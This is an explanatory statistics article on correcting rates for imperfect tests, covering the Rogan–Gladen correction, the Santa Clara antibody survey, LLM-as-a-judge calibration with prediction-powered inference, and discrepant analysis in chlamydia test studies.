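The estimate is negative whenever the observed rate falls below the estimated false positive rate, which can easily happen when a condition is rare. At 1% prevalence, the reference in the example would call 2.9% of people positive, including 2.0% who don't have the condition. An evaluator who put its specificity at 97% would get a prevalence of −0.1%, and one who put it at 99% would get 2.1%. An error of one percentage point in specificity shifts the estimate by about one point, which is a tenth of a 10% prevalence but as large as a 1% prevalence.

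Chance has the same effect even when the error rates are known exactly. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 were ill, the reference would give 20 false alarms on average, but one survey might have 15 and another 25. The corrected prevalence would be −0.6% with 15 false alarms and +0.6% with 25. Over many surveys these errors cancel out.

Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, since a rate cannot be negative. Underestimates then no longer fully offset overestimates, so the average estimate in this example would be about 0.2% even though nobody is ill. Truncation therefore biases estimates of low rates upwards on average, although any single estimate raised to zero is still too low unless nobody has the condition.

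Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, mention an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that reported only uncorrected rates. Correcting them would have produced negative prevalences in two age groups. Flor and colleagues add that when a correction gives an impossible estimate, it may be better not to correct the rate until someone has checked the test's error rates.

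The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable near 0% or 100%. If a test correctly gives a negative result for all 30 people in a small validation sample, its estimated specificity is 100% and the third term of the variance formula is zero. The interval then leaves out the uncertainty about specificity that remains after testing only 30 people.

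Lang and Reiczigel published an interval in 2014 that avoids this. Before using the variance formula, they add one correct and one incorrect imaginary result to each validation sample, and about four imaginary results, half of them positive, to the survey. Thirty correct results out of 30 become 31 out of 32, so the estimated specificity drops to 96.9% and has some uncertainty. They then shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

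Flor and colleagues used about a million simulated datasets to compare the Lang–Reiczigel interval with four older intervals and a Bayesian one, which starts from a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The older intervals, three of which treat the error rates as known exactly, contained the true prevalence much less often than the intended 95% of the time. The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals both came close to 95%, and the Bayesian ones were slightly shorter.

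The simulation provides less evidence about rare conditions. Flor and colleagues drew true prevalences evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. The even spread also gave the Bayesian method some advantage because it matched that method's starting assumption about prevalence.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute over this calculation began in April 2020. For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tested 3,330 residents for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19, and 50 (1.5%) were positive. The team recruited participants through Facebook, and the sample had a larger share of women and a smaller share of Hispanic residents than the county. Weighting the sample to match the county's sex, ethnicity and postcodes raised the rate to 2.8%.

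After correcting for the test's errors, the team estimated in its first preprint that the prevalence was between 2.5% and 4.2%, depending on which validation data it used. That range meant 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. It also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, well below estimates of 0.5% to 1% from other places.

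Of 401 samples from people assumed not to have been infected, 399 tested negative, which gives an estimated specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%. At 99.5%, about 17 of the survey's 50 positives would be false. At 98.3%, the test would produce about 57 false positives if nobody had been infected, which is more than the total number of positives in the survey.

Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would bring their estimate under 1%, with a lower limit of zero. But their intervals were too narrow even for the data they already had. They estimated a prevalence of 2.75% (±0.74 percentage points) using all the validation data combined. The variance formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.8 points from the 401 negative samples alone.

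Without the weighting, the corrected prevalence is about 1.2%, and the 401 samples account for nearly three quarters of its variance. Of those samples, 371 came from the manufacturer's data. The first preprint counted 369 of the 371 as negative, but the correct number was 368. With the manufacturer's specificity alone and a sensitivity of 82.8%, changing 369 to 368 lowers the corrected prevalence from 1.17% to 0.85%.

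In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), two of whom were on the survey team, offer an interval that is slower to compute but safer. For each possible prevalence, they simulate data under the plausible combinations of observed rate, sensitivity and specificity. They reject that prevalence only if the real data would be surprising under every combination. With the manufacturer's 371 samples, the interval for the unweighted prevalence is 0 to 2.06%, almost identical to the Lang–Reiczigel interval of 0 to 2.0% for the same data.

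Cai and colleagues also simulated surveys like this one with a true prevalence of 1.2% and a specificity of 99.6%. The usual interval, calculated on a transformed scale that keeps it above zero, contained the true prevalence in 88.6% of simulations, while theirs contained it in 98.2%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that the probability distribution for the Santa Clara prevalence has a second peak at zero. The usual interval fails partly because it relies on an approximation built around a single peak, which misses the second one.

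Within two weeks, Bendavid and colleagues revised the preprint using 3,324 negative samples from 13 sources. The combined specificity was still 99.5%, but its interval narrowed to 99.2% to 99.7%. They estimated an unweighted prevalence of 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) and a weighted prevalence of 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%). With the larger sample, Cai and colleagues' method gives a similar unweighted interval of 0.68% to 1.87%.

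These intervals exclude zero only if it is right to pool the 13 sources. Gelman (2020), in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, lists the results of each. Seven of the sources, with 2,412 samples in total, had no false positives. The other six, with 912 samples, produced all 16 false positives, a rate of 1.8%. In one of them, 2 of 31 samples were false positives. If specificity varies this much between sources, its value in the survey could have been well below the pooled figure, and false positives alone could then account for the survey's 1.5% positive rate.

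Cai and colleagues suggest that the specificity was higher. Some of the supposedly negative samples date from the pandemic, and the donors had only tested negative on PCR, which can't rule out a past infection. They argue that most of the false positives among the controls were probably real infections. If so, the reference standard used to validate the antibody test was itself imperfect.

### A Bayesian reanalysis

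Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey with a model that treats prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns. Each gets a prior, a probability distribution describing what the researcher believes before seeing the data. The model then weights every combination of the three by how well it predicts both the survey and validation results. Adding up the weights for each value of prevalence gives the final distribution of prevalence.

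Uncertainty about the error rates carries through to the prevalence automatically, without the approximations behind the variance formula. The estimate also can't be negative, because the priors allow only values between 0 and 100%. Using the first preprint's data and flat priors, which favour no value over another, Gelman and Carpenter get a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the unweighted prevalence.

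For the revised data, they let the error rates differ between laboratories. Each laboratory's specificity comes from a common bell-shaped distribution (on a log-odds scale), and so does each laboratory's sensitivity. The validation data help to estimate how wide these distributions are, but the model also needs a prior for each width. The answer depends heavily on that choice, as these intervals from Gelman's first analysis and from Gelman and Carpenter's later one show:

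| Data | Assumption about error rates | 95% interval for unweighted prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | Same in every laboratory | 0–1.8% |
| Revised preprint | Same in every laboratory | 0.7–1.9% |
| Revised preprint | May vary widely | 0–16.0% |
| Revised preprint | Probably vary a little | 0.1–2.1% |

The upper limit is as high as 16%, although only 1.5% of people tested positive, because there were only three validation samples for sensitivity, too few to show how much sensitivity varies. With a weak prior, the model allows the survey's sensitivity to be as low as 6.5%, and a test that caught 9% of past infections would give roughly the observed rate if 16% of people had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter considered such a low sensitivity unrealistic and chose a stronger prior, which gives about a two-thirds chance that a new laboratory's sensitivity lies between 78% and 87%.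 This prior rests on a judgement about antibody tests that they could not have drawn from the three samples.

Gelman and Carpenter argue that every method, Bayesian or not, depends on priors in some form. Pooling the validation samples is equivalent to using a prior that rules out any variation between laboratories, and it looks more objective only because nobody has to write the prior down. They cite a non-Bayesian analysis by the statistician William Fithian, who also found that the data could not exclude a prevalence of zero once specificity was allowed to vary.

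Nobody thought the prevalence was really zero, since the county had 956 confirmed cases on 1 April, about 0.05% of its population. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were compatible with both the first preprint's claims and almost no infections, so the data were not strong evidence for either. They could not redo the weighting because the raw data were unavailable. Neither their model nor the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for people volunteering because they suspected they had been infected.

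The published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), still pooled the validation data and kept the estimate of 2.8%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.2%. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports lower rates in the San Francisco Bay Area in early April 2020, with antibodies in 0.26% of 387 hospital patients and 0.1% of 1,000 blood donors. Each rate comes from a single positive person, and neither patients nor donors are typical residents, so these figures don't establish the prevalence in Santa Clara.

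Cai and colleagues suggest that future surveys use a second, independent test on everyone who tests positive. With a specificity of 99.5% and few infections, the first test would give about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. All 17 would probably test negative on a second test with the same specificity, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Some of the antibody test's false positives came from people with very high levels of rheumatoid factor, an antibody common in rheumatoid arthritis. If rheumatoid factor also interfered with the second test, these people would falsely test positive again.

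## Does the correction work when a language model does the grading?

The Rogan–Gladen formula applies unchanged to an LLM judge, with the judge's raw score for a model replacing the observed rate. The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers graded by both humans and the judge. In Lee and colleagues' tests on simulated and real data, the formula removed most of the bias. But it is often less precise than human grading alone, and it can fail badly when the judge's error rates differ between the calibration answers and the test answers.

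### Simulations and Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge from the earlier example, which has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and therefore overstates true accuracies below 75% and understates those above. They ran 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%. Each evaluation had 1,000 test answers, which only the judge graded, and 200 calibration answers, half of them correct. The Lang–Reiczigel interval for the corrected score contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every true accuracy tested. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true accuracies where the raw score is nearly right.

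The corrected intervals are wide, though. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the variance formula gives a margin of about ±9.7 points. Even if the judge graded more test answers, the margin could not fall below ±8.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration answers.

An evaluator can narrow the interval by choosing how many calibration answers of each kind to use. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive for judges with low error rates is

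wrong answers / correct answers = (1/raw score − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

If the judge accepts most answers, sensitivity matters more, so the rule assigns more labels to correct answers. It also assigns more labels to the kind of answer on which the judge has the higher error rate. For the model that is right 90% of the time, the raw score is 84% and the ratio is 0.33, so the 200 labels should cover about 150 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. That reduces the margin from ±9.7 to ±8.4 points. The rule requires rough values for the error rates, which the evaluator can get from a pilot sample of about ten answers of each kind. Nobody knows which answers are correct before labelling them, so the rule is easiest to follow when there is already a pool of labelled answers to draw from.

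The real data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' responses to a prompt and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues estimated each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the comparisons for six models, used 10% of the human votes for calibration, and checked the results against the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

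With intervals that wide, correcting the scores can disturb a ranking that was already right. This table shows how often each judge's scores put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
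| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were usually in the right order, so with few calibration votes the correction mostly added noise. With four times as many, it helped. (The raw scores did worse in the last row because the test set was smaller.)

Lee and colleagues also extend the correction to judges with more than two grades, by estimating how often answers that deserve one grade are given each of the others. They simulated 1,000 papers with six possible grades and a judge that favoured the middle ones. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, and the corrected count of 280 was almost as far off as the judge's count of 322. Six grades require estimates of 30 separate error rates, and 200 calibration papers are too few to estimate them precisely.

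### The correction in published evaluations

Other researchers have begun to use the correction, and their results show how much it depends on the calibration labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model's estimated sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The correction changed the match rate for pairs of AI reviewers by less than a percentage point, because their raw rate was close to 20%, the level at which false positives and false negatives roughly cancel out given those error rates. Pairs that included a human reviewer had raw rates of about 5% to 8%. At those rates, many of the apparent matches would be false positives, so the formula lowers 5% to 2.1% and 8% to 5.7%. The study's main conclusions were the same with or without the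 correction.

The correction was unusable for part of the data in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines whether titles recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. For MovieLens, a film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity was based on only three titles that humans had labelled as missing from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

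Impossible values can also arise when someone applies the formula to the wrong quantity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports corrected accuracies for several judges themselves, not for the models they graded, and 30 of the 35 values exceed 100%. The formula converts the share of positive verdicts into the share of truly positive cases, and a judge's accuracy is neither of these. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time whichever of two responses is better. If 80% is used as the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, the formula gives 0.6/0.6, or 100%. It gives the same result for any judge above 50% that is equally accurate in both cases. If the observed rate instead comes from an easier subset of questions, where the same judge is right more than 80% of the time, the result is above 100%.

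### When human grading alone is more precise

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also leave the judge out and report the share of those answers that humans marked correct. Lee and colleagues compare this human-only score with the corrected score, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of test answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected score can have a lower variance only when both are above 85.4%. When both are 90%, it has a lower variance for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it never has a lower variance, whatever the model's true accuracy.

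Whether a judge is accurate enough can depend on the task. Seven judges fell short of the requirement on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B. Claude-Opus-4.6 was among the closest, but human votes alone would still have given a more precise win rate. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

On harder tasks, there seems to be little reason to use a judge with the Rogan–Gladen estimator instead of human grading. This comparison doesn't cover other ways of combining human labels with a judge's verdicts.

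### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects the judge's score without using sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's score minus the human score on the calibration answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the test answers. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a very large number of test answers. Humans label a random 200 of the same model's answers and mark 52% of them correct, while the judge accepts 61% of those 200. The judge's score is 9 points too high on the calibration answers, so PPI estimates the model's accuracy at 60 − 9 = 51%.

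PPI belongs to a family of estimates that all have the same form:

estimate = human score on calibration answers + λ × (judge's score on test answers − judge's score on calibration answers)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1/J gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate if J comes from the same calibration answers. If J is 0.6 in the example, λ is 1.67 and the estimate is 52 − 1.67 = 50.3%.

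The part in brackets shows whether the judge scored the calibration answers higher or lower than the test answers. In the example, it scored them one point higher. If that point reflected a real difference in quality, multiplying it by 1/J would be right, because one point of raw score corresponds to 1/J points of true accuracy. But when the calibration answers are a random sample of the model's answers, much of the difference comes from chance errors by the judge, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator magnifies them.

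A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the lowest variance. If the test set is very large, this λ is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. With the 90/70 judge and a model that is right half the time, 75% of accepted answers and 12.5% of rejected answers are correct, so λ is 0.625. As the judge gets worse, λ falls towards zero and PPI++ relies more on the human labels.

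Here is what each method achieves with this judge and model, given 200 randomly chosen calibration answers and unlimited test answers:

| Method | λ | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 2.8 points | 320 |
| PPI | 1 | 3.1 points | 263 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 4.6 points | 120 |

The last column shows the effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without a judge. Using the judge with PPI++ narrows the interval as much as adding 120 human labels would, while using it with Rogan–Gladen widens the interval as much as losing 80 would. In large samples, PPI++ can't do worse than human labels alone, because it can ignore the judge by setting λ = 0. The failure of all seven judges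 on Chatbot Arena is therefore partly due to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong grading, no well-behaved estimator has a lower large-sample variance than PPI++ unless it makes further assumptions. In their simulations with a poor judge (60% sensitivity and specificity), the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

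They found a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Both were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Using 10% of the votes for calibration, the average width of the 90% intervals was

- 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++,
- 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI,
- 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

Still, 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 per pair. With that many human votes and no judge, the usual formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ avoided the damage that Rogan–Gladen did, but there is no sign that these judges made the estimates more precise.

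PPI++ can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If the squared correlation is 0.4, unlimited verdicts reduce the variance by 40%. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worthwhile if its squared correlation is above about 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The 90/70 judge has a squared correlation of 0.375 when half the answers are correct, just below the level Arawjo considers worthwhile.

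Arawjo also warns against the common alternative of reporting that a judge agrees closely with humans and then running significance tests on its raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one system produces a statistically significant difference.

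### Restricting the judge's error rates

Another approach, maximum likelihood, estimates the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. On its own, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This prevents implausible estimates of the error rates when there are few labels.

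The method was tested on two tasks: estimating how often a small language model misclassified online comments, and how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe responses. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. When the cases were also divided into three groups by the judge's confidence, with error rates estimated for each group, it was up to about 30% lower, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, reductions of 9% and 30% are like having about 10% and 43% more labels.

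The drawback is some bias, because a 75% interval will often exclude the true error rate. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, more data does not remove the bias, so the unrestricted method is better with enough data. As in prevalence surveys, the false positive rate matters most when positive cases are rare. If a model fails 5% of the time, an error in the judge's false positive rate biases the estimated failure rate 19 times as much as an equal error in its sensitivity to failures.

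### What must stay the same between calibration and test

The comparisons that favour PPI assume that the calibration answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. But an evaluator may want to reuse labels from an older model or a different set of questions.

Rogan–Gladen still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI requires the average gap between the judge's score and the human score to stay the same, and that gap depends on the share of correct answers. With the 90/70 judge, the gap is zero when 75% of answers are correct. If the calibration answers were 75% correct and a new model is right half the time, the judge accepts 60% of the new model's answers. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to the true 50%, but PPI subtracts nothing, so its estimate is 10 points too high. PPI++ does worse, estimating about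 66%, because it relies more on the human score from the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues found this in a simulation where they held test accuracy at 50% and varied calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. They therefore recommend Rogan–Gladen, while Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++ for its precision. PPI++ is the better choice for an evaluator who can label a random sample of each model's own answers. Rogan–Gladen suits an evaluator who has to reuse old labels, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers.

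### Do a judge's error rates transfer between models?

Medical researchers have long known that a test's error rates can change from one group of patients to another, even when the reference is perfect. They call this the spectrum effect. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 88% in a hospital where 80% of the ill patients have advanced disease, but 67% in a screening programme where only 20% do. Each figure is correct for its own group, but using the hospital's figure to correct the screening results would underestimate the prevalence.

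The mix of answers an LLM judge sees depends on the model that wrote them. Some models' mistakes may be harder to spot than others', and some models write correct answers in a style that the judge tends to reject. Fiedler tested what happens when an evaluator estimates a judge's error rates from one model's labeled answers and uses them for another model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer. The calibration labels came only from Qwen's answers.

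In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, so Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated differences were:

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
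| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers overall. With the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, the formula counts most of these acceptances as false positives and gives Gemma 3 an accuracy of 24.4%, less than a third of the true value.

The large-sample bias from using the wrong error rates is

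[accuracy × (actual sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − accuracy) × (assumed specificity − actual specificity)] / assumed J

For Gemma 3, the judge's actual specificity was 34.8%, compared with the assumed 39.5%, and the formula gives a bias of about −46 points. Sampling error accounts for the remaining 6 points. Dividing by J, which was only 0.38 for Qwen's answers, turns a 17-point discrepancy into a 46-point error.

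When an evaluator uses the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. As long as J is positive, the correction can enlarge a difference but never reverse it. In biology, for example, dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by a J of 0.38 gives a corrected difference of about −33. If a judge's raw scores rank two models in the wrong order, correcting with shared error rates keeps that order and makes the gap look larger. The corrections on Chatbot Arena could change the rankings only because the estimated error rates differed between models.

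PPI++ does not solve this problem if the evaluator still labels only one model's answers. Fiedler shows that, in that case, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ did better in biology because answers from both models were labelled, but even then its interval excluded the true difference.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference, with an interval, before sharing error rates between models. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics (a true difference of 0.3 points), but shared calibration put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Separate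 PPI++ estimates were within about 1.2 points of the truth.

A grader can also measure the difference between two models correctly while getting both of their scores wrong. In law, Mistral Large's raw scores were 72% for Gemma 3 and 70% for Qwen, but the models were right only 33% and 31% of the time. The difference was correct only because both scores were too high by almost the same amount, about 39 percentage points.

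These figures may overstate how often judges wrongly reject correct answers. The true label records whether the model chose the right option, but the judge assessed its reasoning, so rejecting a right answer reached through bad reasoning counts as a judge error. Favouritism doesn't explain the result, because Gemma 4 also accepted far fewer of Gemma 3's correct biology answers (75%) than of Qwen's (98%).

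Error rates may vary even more when judges grade agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause of the drop. But such judges would score an agent too low if it took more steps to succeed, even without knowing which agent they were grading.

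Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents that produce different mixes of records. They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction using the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration records, so those rates had no sampling error. The corrected success rates were still wrong by up to 24.5 points, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 simulations. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge is not a general fix, because it makes the judge more consistently wrong on the records where it usually errs.

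One remedy is to estimate separate error rates for short and long records, or for different kinds of task. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 combinations of length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the records to be graded fell into a combination with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 81% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points. When humans instead checked a random 12% of each agent's own records, an estimator related to PPI++ had an average error of about 2 points. This method does not assume that error rates transfer, but the evaluator must pay for new human labels for every agent.

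### A gate that never flags anything

No correction can recover information that the verdicts don't contain. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

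Here a positive case is a conversation with a defect, and the observed rate is zero. The numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is then specificity minus one, which can't be above zero. If the denominator, J, is positive, the corrected rate is therefore zero or negative. If the gate's sensitivity to these defects is zero and its specificity is 100%, J is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

A result of no flags can be informative if the gate's sensitivity is known. With zero flags in 100 conversations, the long-run flag rate is probably below about 3%. If the gate catches 90% of faulty conversations, at most about 3.3% of conversations are faulty. If it catches 20%, the upper limit is 15%, and if it catches none, the result sets no upper limit.

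The gate's rules, more than the language model, explain why it flagged nothing. The system included an LLM judge that scored conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the gate ignored those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate again flagged none. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 were under "brand voice", because the judge's scoring scheme had no category for such defects. The 0% therefore measures the gate's sensitivity, and the judge's own sensitivity may have been much higher.

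Zhang and colleagues also illustrate the correction for a gate that does flag something. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. If a gate with a sensitivity of about 20% flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the gate's exact sensitivity and on its specificity, which nobody has measured. They treat this range as a rough illustration, partly because the 2 of 9 figure refers to types of problem, not conversations.

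Because the gate flagged nothing, PPI would not have gained any information from it either. Given human reviews of a random sample of the conversations, PPI would estimate the overall defect rate as the rate in that sample, just as if there were no gate.

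## Why is it biased to recheck only the disagreements?

An evaluator with a small budget may prefer to recheck only the cases where the test and the reference disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them must be wrong in each of these cases, whereas a random sample would consist mostly of cases where they agree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They run the index test and an imperfect reference on everyone, then use a further test or an expert, called the resolver, wherever the two results differ. If the resolver contradicts the reference, they change the reference's result to match. They then recalculate sensitivity and specificity from the revised results.

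The recalculated figures are usually too high, and this can happen even if the resolver is never wrong.

### Chlamydia tests that found more than culture did

Laboratories were using the method by 1984, and it became popular in the 1990s for evaluating tests for infectious diseases. A prominent example was tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, the most common sexually transmitted bacterium. As Alonzo and Pepe (1998) explain in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, the usual reference was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a specimen. Experts generally agreed that culture almost never gave a false positive but missed some infections.

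Newer tests, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and the ligase chain reaction, copy stretches of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. They found infections that culture had missed, but these positive results counted as false positives when culture was the reference.

Researchers therefore retested the specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture. If the resolver was also positive, they reclassified the patient as infected. Many also retested the less common specimens that were positive only on culture. They did not retest specimens that were negative on both tests, which usually make up most of a study, so the retesting added little work. By 1998, researchers had evaluated tests for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections in this way.

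### Why the figures cannot fall

Alonzo and Pepe set out the calculation before and after resolution. Let a be the number of specimens positive on both tests, b the number positive only on the index test, c the number positive only on the reference, and d the number negative on both. Before resolution,

sensitivity = a / (a + c)

specificity = d / (d + b)

The resolver then divides b into b₊ positives and b₋ negatives, and c into c₊ positives and c₋ negatives. After resolution,

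sensitivity = (a + b₊) / (a + b₊ + c₊)

specificity = (d + c₋) / (d + c₋ + b₋)

Nobody retests the agreements, so resolution can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. Hits go from a to a + b₊ and misses go from c to c₊, so hits can't decrease and misses can't increase. Sensitivity depends on the ratio of hits to misses, so it either rises or stays the same. The same reasoning applies to specificity.

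Alonzo and Pepe apply the formulas to a 1991 study by Wu and colleagues. It covered 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The index test was an enzyme immunoassay (EIA), the reference was culture, and the resolver was PCR. The EIA and culture were both positive for 20 specimens and both negative for 294. Seven specimens were positive only on the EIA and three only on culture. Measured against culture, the EIA had a sensitivity of 87.0% (20/23) and a specificity of 97.7% (294/301).

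PCR was positive for four of the seven specimens that were positive only by EIA, and negative for one of the three that were positive only by culture. After resolution, the EIA's sensitivity is 24/26 (92.3%) and its specificity is 295/298 (99.0%).

A rise like this is not evidence that the index test is better than it first appeared. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, for example, reports that a PCR test's specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% after discrepant analysis and its sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5%. Some of that improvement may be real, but discrepant analysis could not have lowered either figure.

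### The FDA's example of 220 people

To know how far the revised figures are from the truth, we need to know the true status of everyone in the study, including the people on whom the two tests agreed. The FDA guidance contains a hypothetical example with this information. It compares a new test with an imperfect comparator in 220 people, 51 of whom are ill:

| | People | Truly ill | Truly healthy |
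|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the comparator positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both tests negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 ill people and is negative for 168 of the 169 healthy people. A study without a perfect reference would see only the first column of numbers. With a perfect resolver, it would also learn the true status of the nine people on whom the tests disagree. The resolver sides with the new test in eight cases and with the comparator in one, so eight people move from disagreement to agreement:

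| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 86.3% (44/51) | 99.4% (168/169) |
| Measured against the comparator | 90.9% (40/44) | 97.2% (171/176) |
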